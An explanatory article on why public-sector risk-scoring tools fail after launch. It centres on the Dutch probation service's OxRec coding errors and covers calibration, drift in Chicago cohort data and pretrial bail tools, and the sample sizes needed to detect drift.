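# Post-deployment monitoring failures in public-sector algorithmic risk tools

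## What are public-sector risk tools, and what is there to monitor after launch?

A public-sector risk tool is a formula or model that gives a person, family, claim or place a score for a future or hidden event, such as reoffending or fraud. Police forces, probation services, welfare offices and child-protection agencies use the scores to help decide whom to stop, supervise, investigate or refuse. The public body that uses the tool is its deployer, but a university or software vendor has often built it. Some tools are machine-learning models with a hundred or more inputs, and others are short questionnaires scored with points. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) counts both as algorithms, since simple hand-written rules can also play a large part in policy. Officials do not always agree on where the category ends. Members of a task force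 on automated decision systems that New York City convened in 2018 spent months failing to settle on a definition, and one of their questions was whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified.

Governments have long wanted decisions of this kind. The RAND Corporation, a think tank founded in 1948 to do research for the US Air Force, later brought its quantitative methods to city governments across the country. Levy and colleagues think today's tools differ mainly in how deeply they are built into ordinary government work, and cite tight local budgets as one reason agencies buy them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) lists child welfare, criminal justice, public education, unemployment services and homeless services among the areas where agencies now use them.

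One reason to monitor a risk tool after launch is that a wrong number in its formula affects everyone the agency scores, whereas a caseworker's bad habit affects only one caseload. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, and "post-deployment" as the period after a system begins at least partial operation.

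### From records to a decision

A risk tool starts with records such as past convictions, benefit payments, hospital visits or number plates. The software turns these into inputs, like age or the number of earlier reports, and a formula gives each input a weight. In OxRec, a reoffending tool that the Dutch probation service uses, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total for violent reoffending, and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A further calculation turns the total into a percentage. The deployer sets one or more thresholds, which are the scores at which a case changes category or triggers an action. Finally, a member of staff sees the score or category and decides what to do. A decision that departs from the tool's score or recommendation is called an override.

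Somebody also has to choose, much earlier, which event the tool will predict. The event must appear in the records, so it usually stands in for what the agency cares about. For example, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool in Santa Clara County, California, combines data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become heavy users of costly public services in the next year. The county aims to give those people priority for permanent housing. Levy and colleagues point out that high cost may go with high need, but that young people who cost little now could suffer more over the long run and still rank low. An accuracy check would not find that problem, because the tool would be predicting what its builders asked for.

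The best-known American risk tool in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. Its first version used more than 100 factors for each child named in a call to the county's hotline, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). It scored each child from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score among the children. A supervisor then decided whether to send an investigator.

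The policing example involves fewer steps. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme that uses AI to analyse the agency's stored licence-plate readings, label vehicles "suspicious" based on their driving patterns and flag them for officers to pull over.

All three of these tools single out a particular person, though the Border Patrol's does so through the driver's car. Other tools score places. A place-based policing tool forecasts where crime will happen, and the force sends patrols there. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that crime is not randomly distributed, so the premise is sound enough. But a place-based score is harder to contest because it isn't attached to a named person. It can also distort the crime data it relies on, because officers record more offences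 in the streets they patrol than in the ones they skip. Some tools combine both types of score. OxRec scores people, but one of its inputs is a score for the person's neighbourhood.

### Ranking people well and still getting the risk wrong

The base rate is the share of people scored who turn out to have the outcome the tool predicts. A false positive is a person the tool flags who does not have the outcome, and a false negative is a person it does not flag who does. AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. Calibration measures how well the predicted percentages match what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people scored at 20% should have the outcome.

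A tool can do well on AUC and badly on calibration. Suppose an agency's tool sorts 1,000 people into three groups by their predicted risk of reoffending within two years.

| Group | People | Tool's prediction | Predicted reoffenders | Actual reoffenders | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 600 | 20% | 120 | 60 | 10% |
| Middle | 300 | 50% | 150 | 90 | 30% |
| Upper | 100 | 70% | 70 | 50 | 50% |
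| All | 1,000 | 34% | 340 | 200 | 20% |

The base rate is 20%, and the tool overstates the risk in every group. The AUC is calculated by pairing each of the 200 people who reoffended with each of the 800 who did not, which makes 160,000 pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in 86,100 pairs, and the two scores tie in another 53,800. Counting each tie as half gives 113,000 out of 160,000, or 0.71.

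If the tool is corrected so that the groups get 10%, 30% and 50%, the order of the scores doesn't change and the AUC is still 0.71. AUC depends only on that order, so it can't reveal an error that leaves the order unchanged. An evaluation that reported only AUC would produce the same result for the faulty tool and the corrected one.

The inflated scores would change how the agency treats people in the middle group. Suppose it classes anyone at 40% or above as high risk. With the inflated scores, it flags 400 people, of whom 140 reoffend and 260 do not. With the correct scores, it flags 100, of whom 50 reoffend and 50 do not. The fault therefore adds 210 false positives. It also cuts false negatives from 150 to 60, which a police chief might like, but this amounts to lowering the threshold without anyone having decided to do so.

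How much this matters depends on how the agency uses the score. If it has the staff to visit 100 families a month and takes the top 100, only the order matters and the inflated percentages do no harm. If a fixed threshold triggers an action, or a percentage goes into a report for a judge, calibration matters a great deal. Once the outcomes are known, calibration is easy to check by comparing the 340 predicted with the 200 observed.

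Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) first tested OxRec on Dutch data in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*. They found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.69, but the unadjusted tool predicted far more offences than occurred. It had been built on data from Swedish prisoners, and Dutch base rates were lower. The researchers scaled the predictions down before the tool went into use.

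Their results also show that a tool's errors depend heavily on the threshold. For violent reoffending by former prisoners within two years, a threshold of 10% flagged 91% of those who reoffended and 68% of those who did not. Raising it to 30% reduced these figures to 12% and 6%. No setting avoids both kinds of error, and a threshold that suits one country may be useless in another. Among the Dutch prisoners, 16% reoffended violently within two years. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, reported 43% in their English sample, though differences in the records may explain some of the gap.

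### Five things to watch, and who can watch them

After launch there are five things to monitor: the input data, the calculation, the accuracy of the predictions, how staff use the score, and the effect on people. Rao and colleagues, who write mainly about generative AI, use six categories instead: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Their functionality category would cover data, calculation and accuracy together. For risk tools it helps to keep these three separate, because they can fail independently and different people can see each one.

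A tool's input data can change even if the tool doesn't. For example, an office may redefine a category, or another agency may stop sending data. In Allegheny County, a new way of classifying mental-health diagnoses made some inputs much more or less common than in the historical records, and analysts had to spot this by hand. The deployer is best placed to monitor these changes because it holds the records. It can compare this month's inputs with those used to build the tool, without waiting to learn how any case turned out. A vendor can do the same only if the deployer shares live data.

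The calculation is the quickest thing to test. An examiner runs a set of cases through the live software and through an independent copy of the formula, then compares the answers. Any difference between the model researchers validated and what the running software computes is an implementation error. Allegheny's researchers ran such a comparison just before launch. Deployers and vendors can repeat it after every software update. An inspectorate's options depend on its audit access, meaning which documents, outputs, data, code, staff or running systems an outside examiner may see or test. A journalist can recompute an example from a published formula, but that does not show what the agency's software computes.

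Accuracy takes longer to measure, since a two-year prediction can't be checked for at least two years. Agencies also face the problem of selective labels, because they learn the outcome only for cases that someone chose to investigate. A fraudulent claim that nobody investigated is recorded as honest, so the tool's misses stay hidden. One way around this is to use an outcome that doesn't depend on the agency's own choices, as Allegheny's researchers did when they compared scores with hospital records of injuries. This work falls to the deployer, or to researchers and inspectors who can link the deployer's records to another organization's. A court can hardly judge calibration because it sees one case at a time.

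Monitoring the use of the score means checking whether staff run the tool, when they see the score and whether they override it. Most of this is in the deployer's logs, and inspectors can also interview staff. The figures are hard to interpret. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report on a 2025 investigation, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate found that probation officers' final judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases, but it could not determine whether the officers would have judged differently without the tool. A court can sometimes learn more from a single case, when the report before the judge gives both the score and the officer's reasons.

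Effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the tool. Good prediction does not guarantee a good effect. Fazel and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of such tools, conducted among outpatients. Where clinics had added a structured risk assessment, criminal outcomes did not improve, and results for violent crime were worse. Sometimes a comparison arises by chance. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large US county where a technical constraint in the case-management software made access to a child-protection score vary in a way close to an experiment. Courts and journalists are especially useful for learning about effects, because they hear from the people affected. Journalists may also make monitoring possible by revealing a programme, as Associated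 Press reporters Byron Tau and Garance Burke did with the Border Patrol programme in 2025.

Most guidance makes the deployer responsible for monitoring. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 10* makes jurisdictions responsible for evaluating, monitoring and auditing the risk assessment tools they use, and says they should periodically publish an independent review. In British policing, the College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* guidance tells forces to have contingency plans in case they find an unacceptable risk, and to identify what else would be affected if they stopped the AI. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a British case study of criminal justice, recommends including the plan for monitoring a tool in its documentation. Rao and colleagues still list responsibility for monitoring among the field's open questions. The deployer holds most of the evidence,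 but would be embarrassed if a fault were found.

### Wrong from the start, drifted, changed or withdrawn

News that an agency's algorithm "failed" can refer to any of four situations, and they call for different responses.

A tool can be wrong from its first day. The Dutch inspectorate found that OxRec's software had contained errors ever since the probation service began using it in 2018. Many routine checks look for changes, such as a jump in the average score or a drop in the AUC, so they miss a fault that was present at launch. To find it, someone has to compare the tool with an outside reference, either the validated formula or what happened to the people it scored. If they find such a fault, every score since launch is in doubt.

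Drift is a change over time in the people scored, the data, or the link between data and outcome that makes a tool less accurate. Correcting the code will not fix drift, because the software may still compute exactly what the researchers validated. The deployer has to recalibrate the tool or rebuild it on newer records. Drift seldom has a clear starting date, so it is hard to tell which past decisions it affected.

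When the deployer changes the tool itself, the change at least has a date. A version is one fixed combination of model, inputs, thresholds and rules of use, so moving a threshold creates a new version even if the formula stays the same. The new version may well be better, but the existing evaluation covers the old one, and agencies and critics can keep quoting results for a tool that is no longer in use.

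Withdrawal is the decision to pause or stop using a tool. It is little evidence of the tool's quality, because an agency may drop a sound tool over cost, a court ruling or a change in political leadership, and may keep a faulty one running while programmers repair it. Withdrawal also doesn't settle what happens to the people already scored. That is part of retirement, when the agency replaces the tool, handles its data and corrects past decisions.

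## How can a tool miscalculate for years without anyone noticing?

The Dutch probation service used OxRec for about seven years with two of its formulas swapped. Nothing visibly broke, because when officers entered their answers, the tool still produced a believable percentage, which went into a report for the prosecutor or the judge.

The Dutch probation service consists of three organisations, one of them part of the Salvation Army. They advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted offenders. Each time they give advice, an officer has to complete OxRec, a risk tool that researchers at Oxford University developed in 2016. The Dutch version asks for thirteen characteristics, including age, education, income and earlier violent convictions. It estimates the chance that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, both for any offence and for violent offences only. According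 to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

### Three faults in the code

OxRec's weights, and the formula that turns their total into a percentage, come from Cox proportional hazards regression, a technique from the 1970s for estimating how long patients survive. (It is so traditional that Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, ask whether OxRec counts as AI under EU law.) In its general form, a Cox model calculates:

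risk = 1 − S^(e^T)

T is the person's total and e is about 2.718. S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend during the period. The risk is higher when T is higher or S is lower.

OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. Given the same answers, the formula for detained people produces a higher risk of reoffending. When an officer entered the answers correctly, the live software added up the weights and checked whether the person had been detained, but then applied the other group's formula. As a result, it overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for people who had.

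The second fault was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. On its own, this would have assigned these people the wrong formula. But because the two formulas were swapped, they got the one for detained people, which was correct.

The third fault was a wrong number in the code. In the published model for general reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.571 to the total, but the inspectors found 0.512. In a Cox model, this means that drug misuse multiplies the underlying rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77. Leaving aside the adjustments made for the Netherlands, a drug user whose risk should be 51% would get 49%. OxRec's threshold for "high" general risk is 50%, so this person would be rated "medium" instead.

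### What the 21% figure measures

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors built a dataset of every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They scored each one twice, once with the correct formulas and weights and once as the probation service's software did. The second calculation also included the service's way of leaving out two of OxRec's original inputs, a problem of method rather than a coding error, so the results in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* cover all of these problems together.

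| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk underestimated | 75% of combinations | 58% of combinations |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 points |
| Risk category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Risk category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

No combination produced exactly the right percentage. Most still fell in the right category because the categories are wide. For general reoffending, for example, "medium" runs from 30% to 50%. Swapping the two groups' formulas affected the violent-reoffending scores less because those formulas are more similar.

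These are shares of combinations, not of people. The inspectorate's appendix B describes no weighting for how often each combination occurs in practice. In a complete grid, every yes-or-no input is "yes" half the time, so half of the imaginary people are women and half misuse drugs, unlike in any real probation caseload. The number of people who got the wrong category for general reoffending each year could therefore be lower or higher than the roughly 9,000 obtained by multiplying 21% by 43,500.

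Even the direction of the error is uncertain. OxRec has four options for time in detention: under six months, six to twelve, twelve to twenty-four, and longer. The swap lowered scores for the last three. The inspectors found general risk underestimated in 75% of combinations, which matches those three options' share of the grid, but the inspectorate gives no breakdown, so the match may be partly coincidence. The service also uses OxRec on suspects and on convicted people who never went to prison, and the swap raised their scores. If they make up most of the real caseload, overestimates may have been more common than underestimates.

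In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the inspectorate announced that the risk had been wrongly assessed in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", and blamed the swapped formulas. The Dutch text, reprinted in Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, has the same fraction, so it isn't a translation error. The inspectorate did not explain how it got this figure. It may have counted combinations with at least one wrong category. About 21% had a wrong general category and about 6% a wrong violent one, so the share with either must be between about 21% and 27%. Even if this guess is right, the figure is a share of combinations. The simulation can't show how many recommendations were wrong, because officers were free to disagree with the score.

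### A Swedish formula for Dutch suspects

OxRec would have been a poor fit for the Dutch service even if its code had been correct. Its weights come from data on 37,100 people who spent time in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. By 2025 the data were 16 to 24 years old, and the service was using the tool on people who had not yet been convicted.

Before the launch, the developers tested the tool at the service's request on 15,401 people in the Netherlands from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, which is a drop from "reasonable" to "limited" on the inspectorate's scale. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, both of which the formula treats as signs of higher risk, yet the Dutch group reoffended less.

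The developers scaled the predictions down by multiplying everyone's by the same constant, which corrected only the average. Suppose drug misuse is a weaker sign of reoffending in the Netherlands than in Sweden. After a uniform reduction, drug users would still score too high compared with everyone else. Fixing that requires retraining the model, which means estimating all the weights again from Dutch records. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* identifies two chances to do this that the service did not take, one during the original Dutch test and one later, with the data it had collected since 2018.

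Eleven of the thirteen inputs are also defined differently in the Netherlands than they were when the model was built. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, but the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after one's children. A full-time parent therefore gets a weight that the researchers calculated from people with paid jobs. The developers thought such changes might have contributed to the lower accuracy.

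The Dutch version also leaves out two inputs. One is migration background, which the service dropped because the Dutch constitution forbids discrimination by ethnicity. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. This shortcut is normal when researchers estimate the risk of a whole population, but it is always wrong for individuals, because each person either has a migration background or doesn't. This error alone is enough to explain why no combination in the simulation came out exactly right.

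The other missing input is serious mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch records used in the test had no information on it, so OxRec scores everyone as if they had no such illness. An officer who knows that a client has psychosis has nowhere to enter it, and the client's score comes out too low. Retraining without the two inputs would have adjusted the remaining weights to account for their absence.

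Anyone who read the Dutch test closely could have seen much of this misfit, since the developers reported the lower AUC and the altered definitions. They would not have found the swap there, because the developers had tested the formula and the fault was in the probation service's software.

### Why publishing the formula did not help

OxRec's formula and weights were public, but they showed only what result the tool should give. To notice a fault, someone would also need to know what result the software actually gave for the same answers, and have a reason to compare the two.

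Few people could have checked a score by redoing the sum. Officers had the answers and the result, but their screens did not show the weights, so they couldn't see how a score was calculated. Judges received the percentage and the category. A defence lawyer could in principle have redone the sum, but would have needed all thirteen answers as the officer had entered them, under the Dutch definitions. The service also uses three simpler tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. These show officers the points for every question, so the points can easily be added up. The inspectors found no errors in how the software scored each of these tools on its own. This is consistent with visible sums being easier to get right, but simple sums are also easier to program.

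Publication did expose OxRec's choice of inputs, and the public argument was about those. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the tool's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. Members of parliament asked whether the tool led to ethnic profiling, and Dekker (2020), then minister for legal protection, answered that the neighbourhood score reflected people's socio-economic position. The question was reasonable, and the inspectorate later shared van Dijck's concern. But nobody in the exchange seems to have asked whether the software was calculating correctly.

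An error of five percentage points is hard to spot in a score because no one knows any one person's true risk. Officers often never learn whether the people they advised on went on to reoffend. There was also never a sudden jump in the scores for anyone to notice.

A basic accuracy check might have missed the swap too. If equal numbers of people were detained and not detained, with true risks of 35% and 25%, swapping the two predictions would leave the average at 30%, so the total number of predicted offences would still look right. An analyst would have to check the groups separately to see that the predicted risk was ten points too low for detained people and ten points too high for everyone else.

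*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes a service that did not regularly validate its risk tools after launch and ran too few software tests to catch an incorrect implementation. No single person or committee was responsible for the tools, and the expertise was scattered over three organisations. The three boards made the final decisions, based on advice they received from time to time.

The inspectors found the faults by reading the source code and the functional design, a document that sets out what the software should do, interviewing IT staff, and comparing all this with the published research. The code showed what was wrong at the time of the inspection. To find out how long it had been wrong, they also needed the version-control system, which records every change to the code. Together with the code and the design document, these records showed that all three faults dated from the launch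 in 2018. Without them, the service might have blamed a recent update and assumed that its older scores were sound.

### Seven months from warning to pause

In July 2025 the inspectorate gave the boards of the three organisations its interim findings and drew special attention to OxRec. The ministry learned of them at about the same time. That autumn the service corrected the swap. The ministry received the final report in December, and the service suspended its use of OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report was published.

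Officers kept using the tool for about seven months after the warning. At the usual rate, they would have produced some 25,000 more scores in that time, and for the first part of it the formulas were still the wrong way round. The inspectorate advised repairing all the faults as soon as possible, and suspending the tool if that could not be done quickly. It said it had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work, and that the service expected very harmful effects.

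Struijs, a member of parliament, asked why the service had not stopped using OxRec sooner. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen replied that a pause affects the daily work of many officers, that they first needed new working arrangements, and that an earlier date had not seemed responsible. Under the new arrangements, officers would make the same structured judgement as before, and a colleague might check the result in place of OxRec. It is hard to see why the change took until February. Training several thousand people in a new routine takes time, but a check by a colleague is a fairly ordinary safeguard.

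Officials knew that the advice could have serious consequences. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note written a week before publication, notes that the advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. But the government has not tried to establish which decisions the errors affected. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), its formal response to parliament, expresses regret and explains that nobody can determine afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because the advice always rests on human judgement that cannot be reconstructed.

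Nobody can know what an officer would have written in 2021 on seeing 52% instead of 44%, but the service may still be able to recalculate the scores. The inspectorate thought the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had gathered since 2018, which suggests that the old answers still exist. If they do, the service could run them through the corrected software and count how many people were placed in a category that was too high or too low. This would replace the 21% with a figure based on real cases and identify the cases most worth reviewing. Neither the ministry's response nor Van Bruggen's answers mention such a recount.

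Another member of parliament, Coenradie, asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably been punished too harshly because of an algorithm's estimate. The government answered no (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). That answer offers little reassurance, because nobody has traced the effect of the scores.

The service intends to bring OxRec back, but has promised to first check the whole software implementation and investigate whether the neighbourhood score and income lead to discrimination. It is also setting up a protocol for evaluating its risk tools. Coenradie and Van Bruggen expect parliament to receive an update in autumn 2026. The update should also cover how any changes to the algorithms affect public safety.

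An error is much easier to deal with if it is found before launch. In Britain, the National Data Analytics Solution, a police data project led by West Midlands Police, developed a model to predict who would commit serious violence. This model also had a fault, in its data, but it came to light before any force used the model operationally, so there were no past scores to recalculate and no courts to inform. In 2018, the Dutch service could also have caught its error before launch, with a small check.

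### Four invented people

A reference-case test compares the live software's results with an independent calculation, and it can use invented people. The tester should not be the person who wrote the software, because someone who has misread the formula once will probably misread it the same way again.

The example below shows how this could have worked for OxRec. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses invented values of S, 0.75 for people who have not been detained and 0.65 for people who have. The cases differ only in detention and drug misuse, and every other weight, including the one for length of detention, is set to zero. The weight for drug misuse is the real one.

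For someone without a drug problem, T is 0 and e^T is 1, so the risk is 1 − 0.75 = 25% without detention and 1 − 0.65 = 35% with it. For a detained person who misuses drugs, T is 0.571 and e^T is 1.77, so the risk is 1 − 0.65^1.77, or 53%. The third column shows what software with all three of OxRec's faults would produce, and the last column shows what it would produce if a programmer fixed only the swap.

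| Invented person | Correct score | Score with all three faults | Score after repairing only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never detained, no drug misuse | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| B: detained 3 months, no drug misuse | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| C: detained 12 months, no drug misuse | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| D: detained 12 months, misuses drugs | 53% | 38% | 51% |

Checking A and C would have revealed the swap immediately. Their scores are mirror images of what they should be, which also points to the cause. The service could have done the calculation in a spreadsheet before the first officer logged in.

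A tester who tried only person B would have found a perfect match and approved the software. The test therefore needs at least one case on each side of every cutoff in the code, such as the one at six months. It should also compare percentages, not just categories. After the swap is repaired, person D gets 51% instead of 53%. Both count as "high", so comparing only categories would miss the wrong drug weight.

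Running the test once is not enough either. Allegheny County's tool had a score fault while in use, despite the researchers' comparison before launch. Repairs can also cause new errors. Person B's score is right in the faulty software because the swap and the six-month fault cancel each other out, so repairing only the swap makes the score wrong. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid confirmed to parliament that the service had repaired the swap and made "some adjustments", but did not specify whether these included the six-month rule. If they did not, then between the autumn repair and the February pause OxRec was giving people with short sentences scores that were too low, for the first time since 2018.

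## How does an accurate tool go out of date, and how would its owner know?

OxRec's weights came from Swedish prisoners of the 2000s, so the tool fit the Netherlands poorly from the start. A tool can also fit well at launch and become inaccurate later, even though its code hasn't changed. This is called drift, and it can't be detected from a single score. Someone has to compare many predictions with what happened afterwards, and in some fields the records needed for that comparison are themselves distorted.

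### What can change

A risk tool estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given a person's inputs X, where Y is 1 if the person turns out to have the outcome and 0 if not. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses the standard names covariate shift, label shift and concept shift for three kinds of drift.

Covariate shift is a change in the people scored, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a recession might bring a welfare office thousands of applicants who have never claimed before. The mix of records changes, but an applicant with any given record is as likely to commit fraud as before. A perfect formula would still be accurate, but real formulas are approximations. They tend to be least accurate for the kinds of people who were rare in the original data, such as these new applicants,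 who now make up much of the queue.

Label shift is a change in the base rate, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose reoffending falls across a city from 30% to 20%, and the people who still reoffend have the same sorts of records as before. Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. The overall odds of reoffending drop from 3/7 to 1/4, so each person's odds shrink by the same factor, 0.58. Someone the tool scores at 50% now has a 37% risk. The AUC stays the same, and the agency can repair the tool by making the same adjustment to everyone's odds.

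Concept shift is a change in the relationship between a tool's inputs and the outcome it predicts, written P(Y | X), and the size of the change varies from person to person. Say a court starts texting defendants to remind them of their hearings. A defendant who once missed a hearing because he forgot it is now much more likely to turn up, but one who missed it because he had left the state is not. An earlier missed hearing therefore no longer indicates the same risk of missing another. Applying the same adjustment to every score can't fix this, so the developer has to retrain the tool.

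### Chicago children born a few years apart

The three kinds usually occur together, as they seem to have done in Chicago, where researchers have followed a group of children since the mid-1990s. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,057 of them, with an older group born between 1979 and 1988 and a younger group born in the mid-1990s. Interviewers had recorded things like household income, self-control and neighbourhood poverty at about the same ages in both groups, and the study added Illinois arrest records up to 2020.

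The researchers built models on the older group to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the same models to the younger group. One model used six classic risk factors, including sex, family poverty and low self-control, and another used 35. An agency does much the same when it builds a tool on old records and keeps using it.

| | Six-factor model | 35-factor model |
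|---|---|---|
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger group | 89% | 56% |

The calibration slope is roughly the ratio of actual to predicted arrests, and a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. At a slope of 0.53, the police arrested only about 32 of every 100 people whom the model scored at 60%. The 35-factor model was overstating the risk by more than half, but an analyst who watched only its AUC would have seen a drop from 0.730 to 0.712, which few agencies would act on.

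Montana and colleagues fitted the six-factor model again on the younger group to test whether a single adjustment for rarer arrests would have been enough. The constant term fell, which lowered the predicted chance of arrest from 32% to about 15% for a person whose inputs add nothing to the total. Some of the weights also changed. Having a single parent or caregiver counted for about four times as much as before, and having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant went from lowering the predicted risk to raising it. A uniform correction, like the one OxRec's developers made for the Netherlands, would not have corrected these weights.

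The old and new models also ranked different people as most at risk. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter were in the other's. Some of this difference could be chance, since two models fitted to different small samples will differ even if nothing has changed. The researchers found much closer agreement among several types of model within the older group, but those models all learned from the same people, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was chance.

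The models overpredicted risk in all three racial groups (Black, Latino, and white and other participants). An auditor comparing racial groups could therefore find them treated alike and approve a tool that overstates everyone's risk. Adding a recent arrest to the inputs reduced the overprediction, but the models still overpredicted by about 67% and 35%.

This may not fully apply to tools in use. The children were a sample of the general population, whereas most criminal justice tools score people who have already been arrested or convicted. Montana and colleagues call for repeating the test on such groups. Chicago also had an unusually steep fall in arrests, and many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, so the next tool to go out of date may understate risk instead. Arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour, so a tool that predicts them can go out of date when police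 priorities change. Earlier work on the same children attributed the gap between the groups about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing.

Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist who co-wrote the study, has since built a book around the finding, *Marked by Time* (Sampson, 2026). In it he puts the overprediction at "more than 50 percent", which fits the better of the two models. He also reports that people with high self-control in the 1980s group had the same arrest rates at age 20 as people with low self-control in the 1990s group, and concludes that the meaning of self-control had changed. This looks to be mostly a change in the base rate, as the whole 1990s group was arrested less. The weight for low self-control rose only from 0.300 to 0.325 between the two groups, so low self-control still set a person apart from their peers by about as much.

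New York City didn't update its 2003 pretrial tool until 2020. More frequent updates would help, but Sampson (2026) argues in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* that updating alone can't solve the problem, and that models also need to allow for how risk factors change between generations. Even an updated tool relies on data from an older group. A developer has to wait until about 2020 to learn how people born in 1995 fare up to the age of 24, and then applies the results to people born in 2002. Nobody yet has a reliable way to forecast how the two groups will differ.

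### Bail tools after bail reform

An agency can also cause drift by improving its own work. Koepke and Robinson (2018) made this argument about American courts in *Danger Ahead*. Many courts adopted pretrial risk tools as part of wider bail reforms. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial. Some of the reforms, such as text-message reminders, reduce those risks, but the tools were built on data from before the reforms. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" and expect them to lead judges to jail people unnecessarily.

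Suppose that before the reminders, 30 of every 100 defendants with an earlier missed hearing missed another. If reminders bring in ten who would have forgotten, the real rate falls to 20%, but the tool still gives 30%. The tool can also underestimate risk. If judges start releasing people they would once have jailed, those people may be riskier than their records suggest.

The court can discover the overestimate only from people it releases. Someone jailed because of an inflated score can't miss a hearing, so their case never shows that the score was wrong.

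### Counting predictions against outcomes

The basic check for drift is to add up the predicted probabilities of everyone scored in a given period and compare the total with the number of outcomes observed. The two will rarely match exactly, so the analyst needs to know how large a difference could arise by chance.

If a tool gives each of 1,000 people a 30% risk of an outcome, the expected number who have it is 300. Chance makes the count vary around this with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of people and p is the predicted risk. Here, that is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. If only 240 people have the outcome, the count is 4.1 standard deviations below the expected number. A well-calibrated tool would produce a count that low less than once in 10,000 checks, so something has almost certainly changed.

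Suppose a smaller agency scores 100 people with the same tool. The agency expects 30 outcomes and sees 24, which is the same 20% shortfall. The standard deviation is about 4.6, so the count is only 1.3 standard deviations low. Even if the tool were calibrated, 24 or fewer outcomes would occur about one time in nine. The small agency therefore has no good reason to think its tool has drifted, though it may have drifted as badly as the large agency's.

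(When people have different scores, p × (1 − p) has to be worked out for each person and added up. This usually makes the standard deviation a little smaller. The calculation also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, which is doubtful if, say, the police arrest a whole gang on one night.)

An agency needs data on about 440 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24% at the usual 5% significance level. For a rarer outcome, detecting the same proportional fall, from 5% to 4%, takes about 3,500. Many of the events that worry agencies most, like serious violence or the death of a child, are rarer still.

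The outcomes also take time to arrive. The table assumes that the rate falls suddenly from 30% to 24% and that the tool predicts two years ahead.

| People scored each year | Time to score 440 people | Time from the change to a complete check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 2.4 years |
| 10,000 | 16 days | 2 years |

An agency has to wait at least two years to find out whether its tool is still accurate, however large its caseload. By the time the smallest agency finds out, conditions may well have changed again.

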